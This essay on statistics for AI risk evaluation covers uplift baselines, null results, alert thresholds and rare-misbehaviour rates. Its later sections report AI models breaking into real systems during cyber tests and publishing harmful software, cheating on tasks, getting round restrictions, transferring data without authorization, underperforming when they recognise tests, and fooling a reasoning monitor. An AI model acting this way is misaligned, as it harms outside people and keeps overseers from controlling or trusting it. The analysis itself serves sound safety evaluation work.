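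A good score with a model isn't enough to establish uplift, because people with a search engine may write plans that are nearly as good. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon trial that required any improvement over public tools to be both statistically significant and meaningfully large, and that considered only attacks intended to cause at least 100 casualties. Experts sometimes rated the model's instructions as equal to an expert's, but the trial confirmed material uplift for only one of the four kinds of weapon, radiological.

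### Ten expected deaths a year

Suppose a country of 67 million people faces ten attempted attacks a year, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people. Expected deaths are 10 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 100 a year. If a new AI model makes each attempt 10 per cent more likely to succeed, the chance rises to 0.11 per cent and expected deaths rise to 110 a year. The table compares the 10 extra deaths a year with several limits.

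| Measure of the increase | Size | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.01 percentage points | far below the 25 points of Raman and colleagues |
| Individual risk per year | 1 in 6.7 million | below HSE's broadly acceptable limit of 1 in a million |
| Individual risk over 70 years | about 1 in 96,000 | above the FDA's 1 in a million |
| Frequency of an attack killing at least 50 people | 1 in 1,000 a year | above HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 for one industrial site |

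The measures give different results for the same harm because they treat population and time differently. Individual risk spreads ten expected deaths over 67 million people. In a country of 5 million, the same ten deaths would give each person a risk of 1 in 500,000, above HSE's limit, although the attacks would be no worse. HSE's societal criterion limits how often disasters happen, regardless of population size, and here the model adds about one disaster every 1,000 years. The 70-year result differs from the annual one only because it adds up 70 years of exposure.

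The attack in this example would kill 10,000 people, not the 50 in HSE's criterion, and HSE's guidance for inspectors implies a limit of 1 in a million a year for an accident that size. HSE wrote its criterion for single industrial sites, and a country has many of them, so a larger allowance might be reasonable for a model used everywhere. Even the combined allowance of 200 sites would be only 1 in 5,000 a year, a fifth of what the model adds.

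A developer deciding whether to add a safeguard needs to know the expected number of deaths and the safeguard's cost. At the £1.65 million per death that HSE used in 2008, preventing ten deaths a year is worth £16.5 million. A filter that prevented all ten for £2 million a year would clearly be worth adding, however small the risk to each person.

### Comparing each model with the last

The hypothetical model is responsible for 10 of the 110 expected deaths, and its developer could fairly say that the other 100 would happen anyway. This is the argument for judging a model by its marginal risk. If an equally capable model is already free to download, blocking a second one prevents very few attacks and deprives people of whatever good it would do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models with published weights, treating their added risk as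 minimal if they only reproduce abilities that are already cheap and easy to get.

Koessler and colleagues also prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but they want developers to state it in absolute terms. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. For an AI system that escapes human control, marginal risk and total risk are the same, because the risk would be zero without AI.

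The method fails when the baseline includes other recent AI models. In Anthropic's tests, uplift over internet access alone was 1.53 times for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. If Anthropic had compared each model with the one before, the uplift would have been about 1.1 for Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for Opus 4. Both would have been well below 2.8, and Anthropic would have had much less reason to strengthen its protections for Opus 4.

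Competition makes this worse. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify a release partly by how little risk it adds relative to competitors. If two companies take turns releasing models that are each 10 per cent riskier than the other's last one, both can truthfully describe every step as small, and neither is responsible for the total increase. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also compare their models with ones they expect competitors to release, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to do the same.

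Raman and colleagues call such comparisons a slippery slope, especially for published weights. Once people have downloaded a model, the company can't withdraw it as it could a model that runs on its own servers. A developer that justifies publishing weights by pointing to a competitor's online service may therefore make permanent a risk that the competitor could still have removed.

The usual remedy is a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's tools of 2021 or the 2023 tools that Anthropic used for Opus 4, so that evaluators can see the total effect of many small steps. Anterola and colleagues fix the trend in their threshold for AI research for the same reason. If progress sped up by half every year and researchers compared each year only with the one before, they would never see a fivefold jump, even though the pace after four years would be five times the original.

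A fixed baseline gets harder to use as it ages. Search engines now return answers written by AI, so a control group can't easily work with the internet as it was in 2021. Defences also change, and an ability that was dangerous against software from that time may be harmless against today's. Eventually every new model will exceed the old baseline by a wide margin, including models whose withdrawal would make no difference to the risk. The comparison will still show that the total risk has grown, but not which developer should act to reduce it.

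Developers therefore need both comparisons. Marginal risk helps a company decide whether holding back its model would prevent any harm, and a fixed baseline shows when all the models together have made the world more dangerous. A limit on total risk can use both. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as expected harm over a stated period and proposes a "risk budget" that limits how much each component of an AI system may contribute. A regulator could set a similar budget for a series of releases. Suppose it allowed 50 expected deaths a year above the original 100, and each new model raised the total by 10 per cent. The first four models would bring the total to about 146, and the fifth would take it to 161. The fifth developer would have to add safeguards or wait, even though its model raised the total by the same percentage as the others. To enforce the budget, someone would have to track the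 total across all companies, including those that had already released their models.

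## What a low score or a null result can rule out

Low scores are the hardest test results to interpret when estimating the harm a model could do. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because the testers ran too few trials to detect it, or because they failed to elicit it. Only a lack of ability justifies disregarding the result.

### Significant is not the same as important

Researchers call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large. Whether a difference is significant depends on both its size and the number of trials. Suppose an old model succeeds at a dangerous task 10 per cent of the time, and testers have decided that a rise of 5 percentage points in a new model would matter. The table gives four possible results, each with a 90 per cent confidence interval, the range of rises reasonably compatible with the data.

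| | Whole interval below 5 points | Interval reaches above 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant | 20,000 attempts per model, success rises to 11%, interval 0.5 to 1.5 points | 500 attempts per model, success rises to 20%, interval 6 to 14 points |
| Not significant | 2,000 attempts per model, success rises to 10.5%, interval −1 to 2 points | 40 attempts per model, success rises to 20%, interval −3 to 23 points |

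Testers could set aside both results in the left-hand column, although one is statistically significant. In both results in the right-hand column, the new model did 10 points better. With only 40 attempts per model, chance could explain the rise, and a careless tester would report that the models did not differ. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe treating a non-significant result as evidence of no difference as one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

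Equivalence testing can rule out effects large enough to matter. Researchers choose the smallest such effect before seeing the data. They then test whether the true effect could be that large in the positive direction, and run a second test for the negative direction. If both tests rule it out, the effect is negligible. This is the same as checking that the whole confidence interval lies inside the chosen margins. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) explains that the right interval is the 90 per cent one, because each test allows a 5 per cent chance of error at its own end. For a dangerous ability, only the upper end matters, because the concern is that a model will make attackers more capable.

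Drug regulators already work this way. They treat a new version of a drug as equivalent to the original if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of their levels in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

Someone still has to choose the margin. Tomek and colleagues suggest basing it on the smallest result that would change clinical practice. For AI, that would be the smallest rise that should change a decision about release or safeguards, which uplift thresholds also try to capture. A developer could make the test easy to pass by choosing a wide margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own workings, avoids this problem by publishing the narrowest margin its data support. Reported this way, the comparison with 40 attempts per model would support only the claim that the rise is below 23 points, and readers could decide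 whether that is reassuring.

Testers should also fix the number of trials in advance. Patra and Jha simulated studies in which researchers checked the data 100 times and stopped at the first significant result. The simulated researchers found a nonexistent effect 37.6 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. A developer who kept testing until the interval fell below the margin would make the opposite mistake and call real effects negligible too often.

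### The rule of three

Often a model never succeeds at all. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

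If 100 out of 100 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 failures with no successes, it could be as high as 1 per cent, and after ten, 26 per cent (the rule of three gives 30, because it is less accurate for small n). To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million failures with no successes. That would take 300 trillion tokens at 100 million tokens per attempt, the budget that Anterola and colleagues propose for the 32-step cyberattack.

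Real attackers can also try more than once. If a model succeeds 3 per cent of the time, someone who runs it 100 times has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. So a model that fails all 100 test runs could still nearly always work for an attacker who has 100 tries and can tell which one succeeded.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result supports a lower rate of harmful responses. Suppose a model gives no harmful responses on a benchmark of 520 prompts, and its true rate is either 1 or 0.5 per cent. The clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence for it. If the two possible rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower one. When the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000 and the lower rate is half that, even 100,000 clean prompts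 would not double the odds in favour of the lower rate.

Kaur proposes a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones more sharply. Suppose a team of experts would get harmful output from 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 prompts without harmful output to lower the odds as much if dangerous models produced such output on 0.1 per cent of prompts and safe ones on 0.05 per cent. But if the team would succeed against 90 per cent of both kinds, its failure is no evidence either way, so a high success rate against dangerous models is not enough to make a test informative.

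No number of failures can establish that a model lacks an ability, whereas a single success is enough to establish that the model has it, provided testers can reproduce the result.

### Repeated runs of the same task

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but many AI tests run the same few tasks repeatedly. Suppose a model fails 30 times at each of ten tasks. The 300 failures seem to put its success rate below 1 per cent. But if the model either can or can't do each task, the repeats add no information and the testers have only ten results. The model might then be able to do as many as 26 per cent of similar tasks.

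Most cases fall between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how alike runs of the same task are, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical ones. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 19, and the upper bound rises to roughly 15 per cent. Unfortunately, testers can't estimate ρ from runs that all fail, because such data contain no variation. They have to borrow it from other models or tasks.

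*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a finding from coding tests that the usual interval, which pools all the runs, is about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. It is also about twice as wide as it needs to be for the problems in the test, so the same data can measure performance on a benchmark much more precisely than performance beyond it.

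### Why a score is a lower bound

More runs narrow the interval only for the set-up the testers used. Three thousand failures would show that the model succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts with that prompt, those tools and that time limit. If a better tool raised its success rate to 20 per cent, the earlier interval, however precise, would not apply to the new set-up.

Such tools often become available after the test. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in AI programming between April and December 2025 came from harnesses, the software through which a model edits files and runs commands, and that METR's tests left out the best-known ones. Further training can also improve a model after the test. Anyone who has the model's weights can fine-tune it on the task it failed, and the developer's tests before release can't cover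 every such attempt.

A narrow task can also fail to reveal an ability. Mythos Preview, for example, got stuck before it reached the industrial equipment it was meant to attack. Models can recognise some tests and underperform in them, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural testing alone therefore cannot establish an upper limit on a model's ability unless the model cooperates.

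If a test is so easy that a model passes nearly all of it, the score shows only that the model's ability is at least as high as the test can measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper bound on the model's ability, but could not. METR still judged the model probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend in earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

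The balance had shifted further toward evidence from the developer by September, when METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and what it knew about earlier models. It ran only a few tests of its own, over ten working days. This may have been the best use of the time, but it makes an outside assessment depend on what the developer measures and chooses to share.

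METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model had passed most of the test, which had few very long tasks.

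In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates, and few of the tasks test judgement.

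One evaluation asked models to design tests that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Faisal adds that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below". A count of useful designs would show a null result and hide this improvement.

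A test can also make a model look more useful than it is. Faisal reports that OpenAI's models do worse on work that OpenAI employees give them than on METR's original tasks, whose answers a computer can check. A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do at the tested task with better elicitation, but not on the harm the model would do in the world.

### A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

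The difference between test results and real-world performance matters especially in biology, where success depends partly on manual skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help carried over to a real laboratory.

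The organization Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

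The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2 per cent), as did five without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with language models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without language models and 40.4 per cent with them. The tasks proved much harder than expected, so the trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. They calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

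Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without. The language-model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks. A statistical model combining the tasks estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86 per cent that the true effect is positive. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, but it still makes "no effect" a poor summary of the trial.

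Whether the effect is negligible depends on the margin, meaning the smallest gain that matters. A standard calculation from the main counts gives a 95 per cent interval from about 10 fewer successes per 100 people to 7 more, so the trial rules out a gain of 10 in 100 but not one of 5 in 100. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had earlier estimated that 10 more capable people per 100 science graduates would lead to some 12,000 extra expected deaths a year from deliberate epidemics. If harm fell in proportion, 5 more per 100 would still mean thousands of expected deaths a year, so a margin of 10 in 100 is hard to defend.

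The effect in the trial is therefore uncertain, though probably not enormous. The trial was designed to detect a benefit, and showing that any benefit is negligible usually takes more people. If language models had no effect and 6 per cent of novices succeeded either way, a trial would need about 280 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a gain of 5 percentage points. Ruling out a gain of 2 percentage points would take about 1,700 per group.

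A larger trial would still have measured only how much those models helped those people. The researchers supplied the materials and equipment and simplified some tasks, so real attempts would be harder. But the people with language models had only a four-hour course in using them, and 40 per cent never uploaded an image for analysis. More practised users with newer models might gain more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

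### When a low result can be filed

Regulators face the same problem in advance, when they decide whether a test is worth requiring. Under EU law, a measure must be suitable for its aim, no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and not clearly more burdensome than its benefits justify. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) applies this principle to AI and treats a test as suitable only if it provides a minimum amount of information about the risk.

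Mougan and colleagues judge a test by four criteria. It should be realistic, reflecting the conditions a model would face in practice, and sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance. It should also be specific, measuring abilities that matter in a particular risk scenario, and rigorous, with valid and repeatable measurements. They leave how much of each is enough to case-by-case judgement and list the minimum as an open research problem.

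A test's sensitivity matters most when the score is low. If every model scores zero, the test cannot distinguish a model that is nowhere near succeeding from one that is a single step short. Testers can check sensitivity by giving the test to people or models known to have the ability. If they also fail, the test is at fault. The FDA applies a similar principle when it requires a residue test to be sensitive enough to detect the amount that would matter.

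Realism matters less if the test makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Mougan and colleagues cite HonestCyberEval, which shows a model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. Real attackers don't get this help, so success is only weak evidence of danger. But a model that can't exploit a flaw when testers point to it is unlikely to find and exploit one alone. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests like this and moving to more realistic and expensive ones if the model passes or the result is unclear.

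This works only if the first test is easier in every way that matters. Mougan and colleagues also mention multiple-choice questions and fixed prompts as possible first steps, but such tests usually withhold tools and time. A model that fails them may succeed when given both, so its failure is much less informative than failure with generous help.

Suppose a model with good tools tries to exploit 300 different flaws and fails every time, while human experts with the same information exploit most of them. The upper bound on the model's success rate is about 1 per cent. If the testers had decided beforehand that anything under 5 per cent was too low to matter, they can file the result, along with the set-up and the date. But suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long simulated attack and gets stuck at the same early step each time. Its success rate could still be 26 per cent, even if the attempts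 were independent, and the test has provided no information about the later steps. This result shows only that the test was weak, and the testers should help the model past the obstacle and repeat the test.

A filed finding that depends on today's tools needs to be reviewed again when better tools appear, even if the developer has not changed the model.

### How early the warning should come

Developers can also allow for these limits by acting before a score reaches the level that worries them. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below that level to cover the time between tests. The margin has to be much wider if it is also to cover weak elicitation and statistical error.

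Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of work. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and the developer tests every three months, the horizon can grow by a factor of about 1.8 between tests, so the alert threshold should be about 90 hours. If the upper end of the confidence interval is 5.5 times the estimate, as it was for Opus 4.6, the threshold has to drop to about 16 hours. Allowing for tools that attackers might add later would lower it further.

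The drawback is false alarms. If the 16-hour estimate were exactly right, the model would be a tenth of the way to the dangerous level, and at the current pace its successors would reach that level in about a year. In that case, a developer that responded to every alert with full safeguards would restrict useful models long before it needed to.

As a second example, suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous. Because of weak elicitation, their scores average only 60, while those of the 90 harmless models average 35, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. An alert at 60 would catch 5 dangerous models and flag almost no harmless ones. Lowering it to 45 would catch 9, but it would also flag about 14 harmless models, so most alarms would be false. That may be worthwhile if an alarm leads to a week of extra testing and a missed model could help to kill thousands of people. It would be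 less worthwhile if every alarm delayed a release by six months. Staff who had seen many false alarms might also start to dismiss real ones.

An alert score set below the critical score works best as a screen that triggers better tests first, and costly safeguards only if doubt remains. But no fixed margin between the two scores can give warning of every jump. Scores on Irregular's hardest tasks rose so sharply within months in 2025 that an alert 15 points below a critical score would have given little or no warning.

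Better measurement reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. If METR or a developer could add enough long tasks to lower the top of the interval from 5.5 times the estimate to twice the estimate, the alert in the time-horizon example could move from 16 hours to 45. If the estimate were correct, the alert would then come about six and a half months early instead of a year early.

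## When a rare misbehaviour matters

An alert set below the critical score works for abilities because they mostly grow from one model to the next, whereas a tendency to misbehave can rise in one model and fall in the next. The tendency is also a rate rather than a level of skill, so misbehaviour too rare to appear in any test may still cause trouble every day once millions of people use the model.

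### How the setting changes the rate

Anthropic found in 2026 that several of its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models online. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. The discovery had led the company to search roughly 481 million transcripts, and it found no others as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs in total, or about one transcript in 69 million.

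Rates were far higher in two other tests. In a separate test of Claude Mythos 5, the AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. In an Anthropic test that recreated parts of the company's own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time.

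These figures cover different models and somewhat different actions, but most of the gap comes from the denominator. The 481 million transcripts include a vast number in which a model had no opportunity to attack anyone. A developer who wants to know how often such incidents have happened needs the wide search, while one about to run a similar test should pay more attention to the 80 per cent rate. Quoting only the smallest rate can make the behaviour look negligible.

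The rate also depends on what the model reads during the task. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident and added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Similar changes had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when there was unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

All copies of a model share its tendencies, so many can misbehave at once. A company can dismiss the one reckless employee in 10,000, but 10,000 copies of a reckless model will all tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. This could happen, for instance, when a software update shows thousands of copies the same confusing error message on the same day. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four separate runs of one test attacked the same real company.

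### From a rate to a number of harms

The expected harm from a tendency is a product of four factors:

serious harms = rate × exposure × chance of serious harm × chance of not being caught

The rate is the number of misbehaviours per session, and exposure is the number of sessions. The last two factors are the chance that a misbehaviour would do serious harm and the chance that nobody stops it in time.

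Suppose a model misbehaves once in 100,000 sessions and handles 10 million sessions a day. It will misbehave about 100 times a day. If 1 in 10,000 of those cases would do serious harm and nothing catches them, there will be about four serious harms a year. If the developer's monitoring stops nine in ten, there will be about one every three years.

Whether four serious accidents a year is too many depends on what counts as serious, since four deaths are worse than four deleted customer databases. The yearly average also doesn't show whether accidents happen together. Forty accidents on one day every ten years give the same average as four separate accidents every year.

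The chance that a misbehaviour causes serious harm is usually the hardest factor to measure. In this example, testers who ran a million sessions would find about ten misbehaviours, with only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of them caused serious harm. They would have to estimate the chance of serious harm by reading the ten cases and judging what each might have led to with worse luck.

A monitor can also be less effective than its overall catch rate suggests. Suppose it stops 99 per cent of all misbehaviours but only half of the serious ones. The overall figure would imply about one serious harm in 27 years, when the true number is nearly two a year. Anthropic found a real case of this problem when it checked whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, caught the others but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident,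 because the monitor too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. A separate set of monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

### Published rates and their denominators

Some organizations now publish misbehaviour rates regularly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measures reward hacking (cheating to complete an ordinary task) and how often attackers get past a model's refusals. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the rates Anthropic's monitoring found when the model was used inside the company.

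| Behaviour | Model | Rate | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on an ordinary task | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | run |
| Cheating on an ordinary task | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | run |
| Cheating on an ordinary task | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | run |
| Cheating on an ordinary task | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | run |
| Giving in to a request for help with biological weapons | GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.9% | attempt |
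| Giving in to a request for help with biological weapons | Gemini 4 Neon | 6.2% | attempt |
| Getting round a restriction | Claude Mythos Preview | under 0.01% | completion |
| Clear dishonesty | Claude Mythos Preview | under 0.0002% | completion |
| Transferring data without authorization | Claude Mythos Preview | under 0.0002% | completion |

The rates for Mythos Preview look thousands of times lower than some of the others partly because they are measured per completion. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can take hundreds. If a run has 200 completions and each has a 0.01 per cent chance of getting round a restriction, about 2 per cent of runs will contain at least one case. That is higher than the cheating rate of GPT-6.2 Astra, though the behaviours differ. Monitoring also counts only the cases the monitor detects, while Gray Swan's testers choose scenarios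 in which cheating is possible.

Gray Swan's cheating rate is an average over 25 scenarios. A model with an average of 0.8 per cent might cheat at that rate in every scenario, or it might cheat in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, the model has a specific fault that its developer can look for and fix, and the model is dangerous for any customer whose work resembles that scenario.

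In one set of tests described in the notes on Mythos Preview, testers wrote the beginning of each model's output. Mythos Preview then behaved destructively 18 to 25 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 40 to 48 per cent of the time. These results are useful for comparing the two models under pressure, but they can't be used as the rate in the formula unless the exposure counts only sessions that put the model under the same pressure.

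### Forecasting what a small test will miss

A test with a few thousand prompts will usually contain no examples of a behaviour that occurs once in a million sessions. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the behaviour's rate but does not predict the rate itself. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict it using information that a pass-or-fail result discards.

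Models answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that fails to produce harmful output once may succeed on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimate this for every prompt in a small test, take the ten prompts with the highest values, and look at how the highest value grows with the number of prompts. If p is the elicitation probability of the worst prompt among n, they assume that

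log(1/p) = C ÷ n^k

where C and k are numbers that they fit to those ten prompts. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. As powers of ten, these are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so ten times as many prompts cut the exponent by a third. The formula cuts it by another third for every further factor of ten:

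| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst prompt produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

The test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers, but the forecast is that a million users would include someone with a prompt that works one time in fifteen. Harmful answers can also appear when no single prompt works often, since sending a million prompts that each work once in 100,000 tries would produce about ten.

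Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance, then used only 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst among up to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000, this rose to 86 per cent. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, understating the risk. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests was too low 72 per cent of the time.

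Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. They varied the system prompt and asked the model multiple-choice questions. When no system prompt in the small test had made the misaligned answer more likely than the aligned one, the forecast probability was off by 14 percentage points on average. They acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it has real tools.

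Most of the experiments on dangerous information measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because this takes little compute. A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a key term. In 75 per cent of cases, its forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

The method assumes that people will use the model in the same ways as the testers did, only more often. Attackers who adapt their prompts to the model break that assumption. The experiments also went no further than 1,000 times the size of the test. A service with 10 million sessions a day reaches 10,000 times the size of a 1,000-prompt test on its first day. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but they lacked the resources to check.

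New situations are probably a bigger problem than scale. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its boundaries, so extrapolating from its existing tests would not have covered that combination. Williams and colleagues later reduced the mismatch between tests and real use by replaying real conversations, but they still greatly underestimated GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking. Anthropic still says that building tests that give a representative picture of a model in use is an open research problem.

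### What a single case can prove

An audit of randomly chosen sessions can estimate how often a misbehaviour occurs, whereas a red team searching for the worst behaviour, or an engineer who stumbles on a strange transcript, shows only that it exists. If an audit finds one case in 100,000 sessions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000. At 10 million sessions a day, that is between 2.5 and more than 500 cases daily. A case found by deliberate search supports no such estimate, because nobody knows how many ordinary sessions the search was equivalent to. Jones and colleagues warn that such searches can find behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice.

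A single case should still change a decision if a repeat could do enough damage. At 10 million sessions a day, a behaviour that occurs once in a billion sessions will appear about four times a year, and no developer can run the 3 billion clean sessions needed to rule it out. The developer can wait for a better estimate if the worst plausible repeat is a rude message, but not if it is the destruction of a hospital's records, because more people would be harmed while the developer waited for more cases.

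Signs that a model planned its actions are another reason to act on one case. A random slip tends to end quickly, so a model that gets past one obstacle after another is less likely to be making isolated mistakes. In Anthropic's four incidents, each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In the worst, Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Attempts to hide the evidence would have made the case even more alarming, but Anthropic found none.

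Evaluators should judge planning by what a model does, because the reasons it gives can mislead them. In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September Anthropic thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, and it regretted basing such strong claims on what they wrote.

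It also matters whether the behaviour appears in more than one setting. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside company, which suggests that something about those tests encouraged the behaviour. But a fault in that company's tests cannot explain everything, because the incidents involved four different Claude models and the AI Security Institute saw unsanctioned actions from Mythos 5 in a test of its own.

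If testers provoked the behaviour, its importance depends on how often other people will do the same. In these tests, the models were instructed to carry out a simulated attack, and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. Anthropic therefore thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. That argument is reasonable, but it is less reassuring for professional security testing, where people routinely give models such instructions.

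Developers can check whether a single case, alarming or reassuring, is representative by rerunning it. They restart the model many times from a chosen point in the transcript to estimate how often it does the same thing in that situation. One of Anthropic's internal research models had broken into outside systems but stopped as soon as it realized that they were real. In most of the reruns the model kept attacking, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

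### Anthropic's argument that the expected harm is low

Anthropic also gives its models an overall rating for the risk of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged the risk that a model's misaligned actions would substantially contribute to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible", and so did not call it de minimis. By August 2026 the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings was "low".

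Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reaches that rating through eight claims. Three of them divide misalignment by how much anyone knows about it:

- The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
- Severe misalignment that is unknown and affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely.
- The expected harm from severe misalignment that is unknown and appears only in certain contexts is low.

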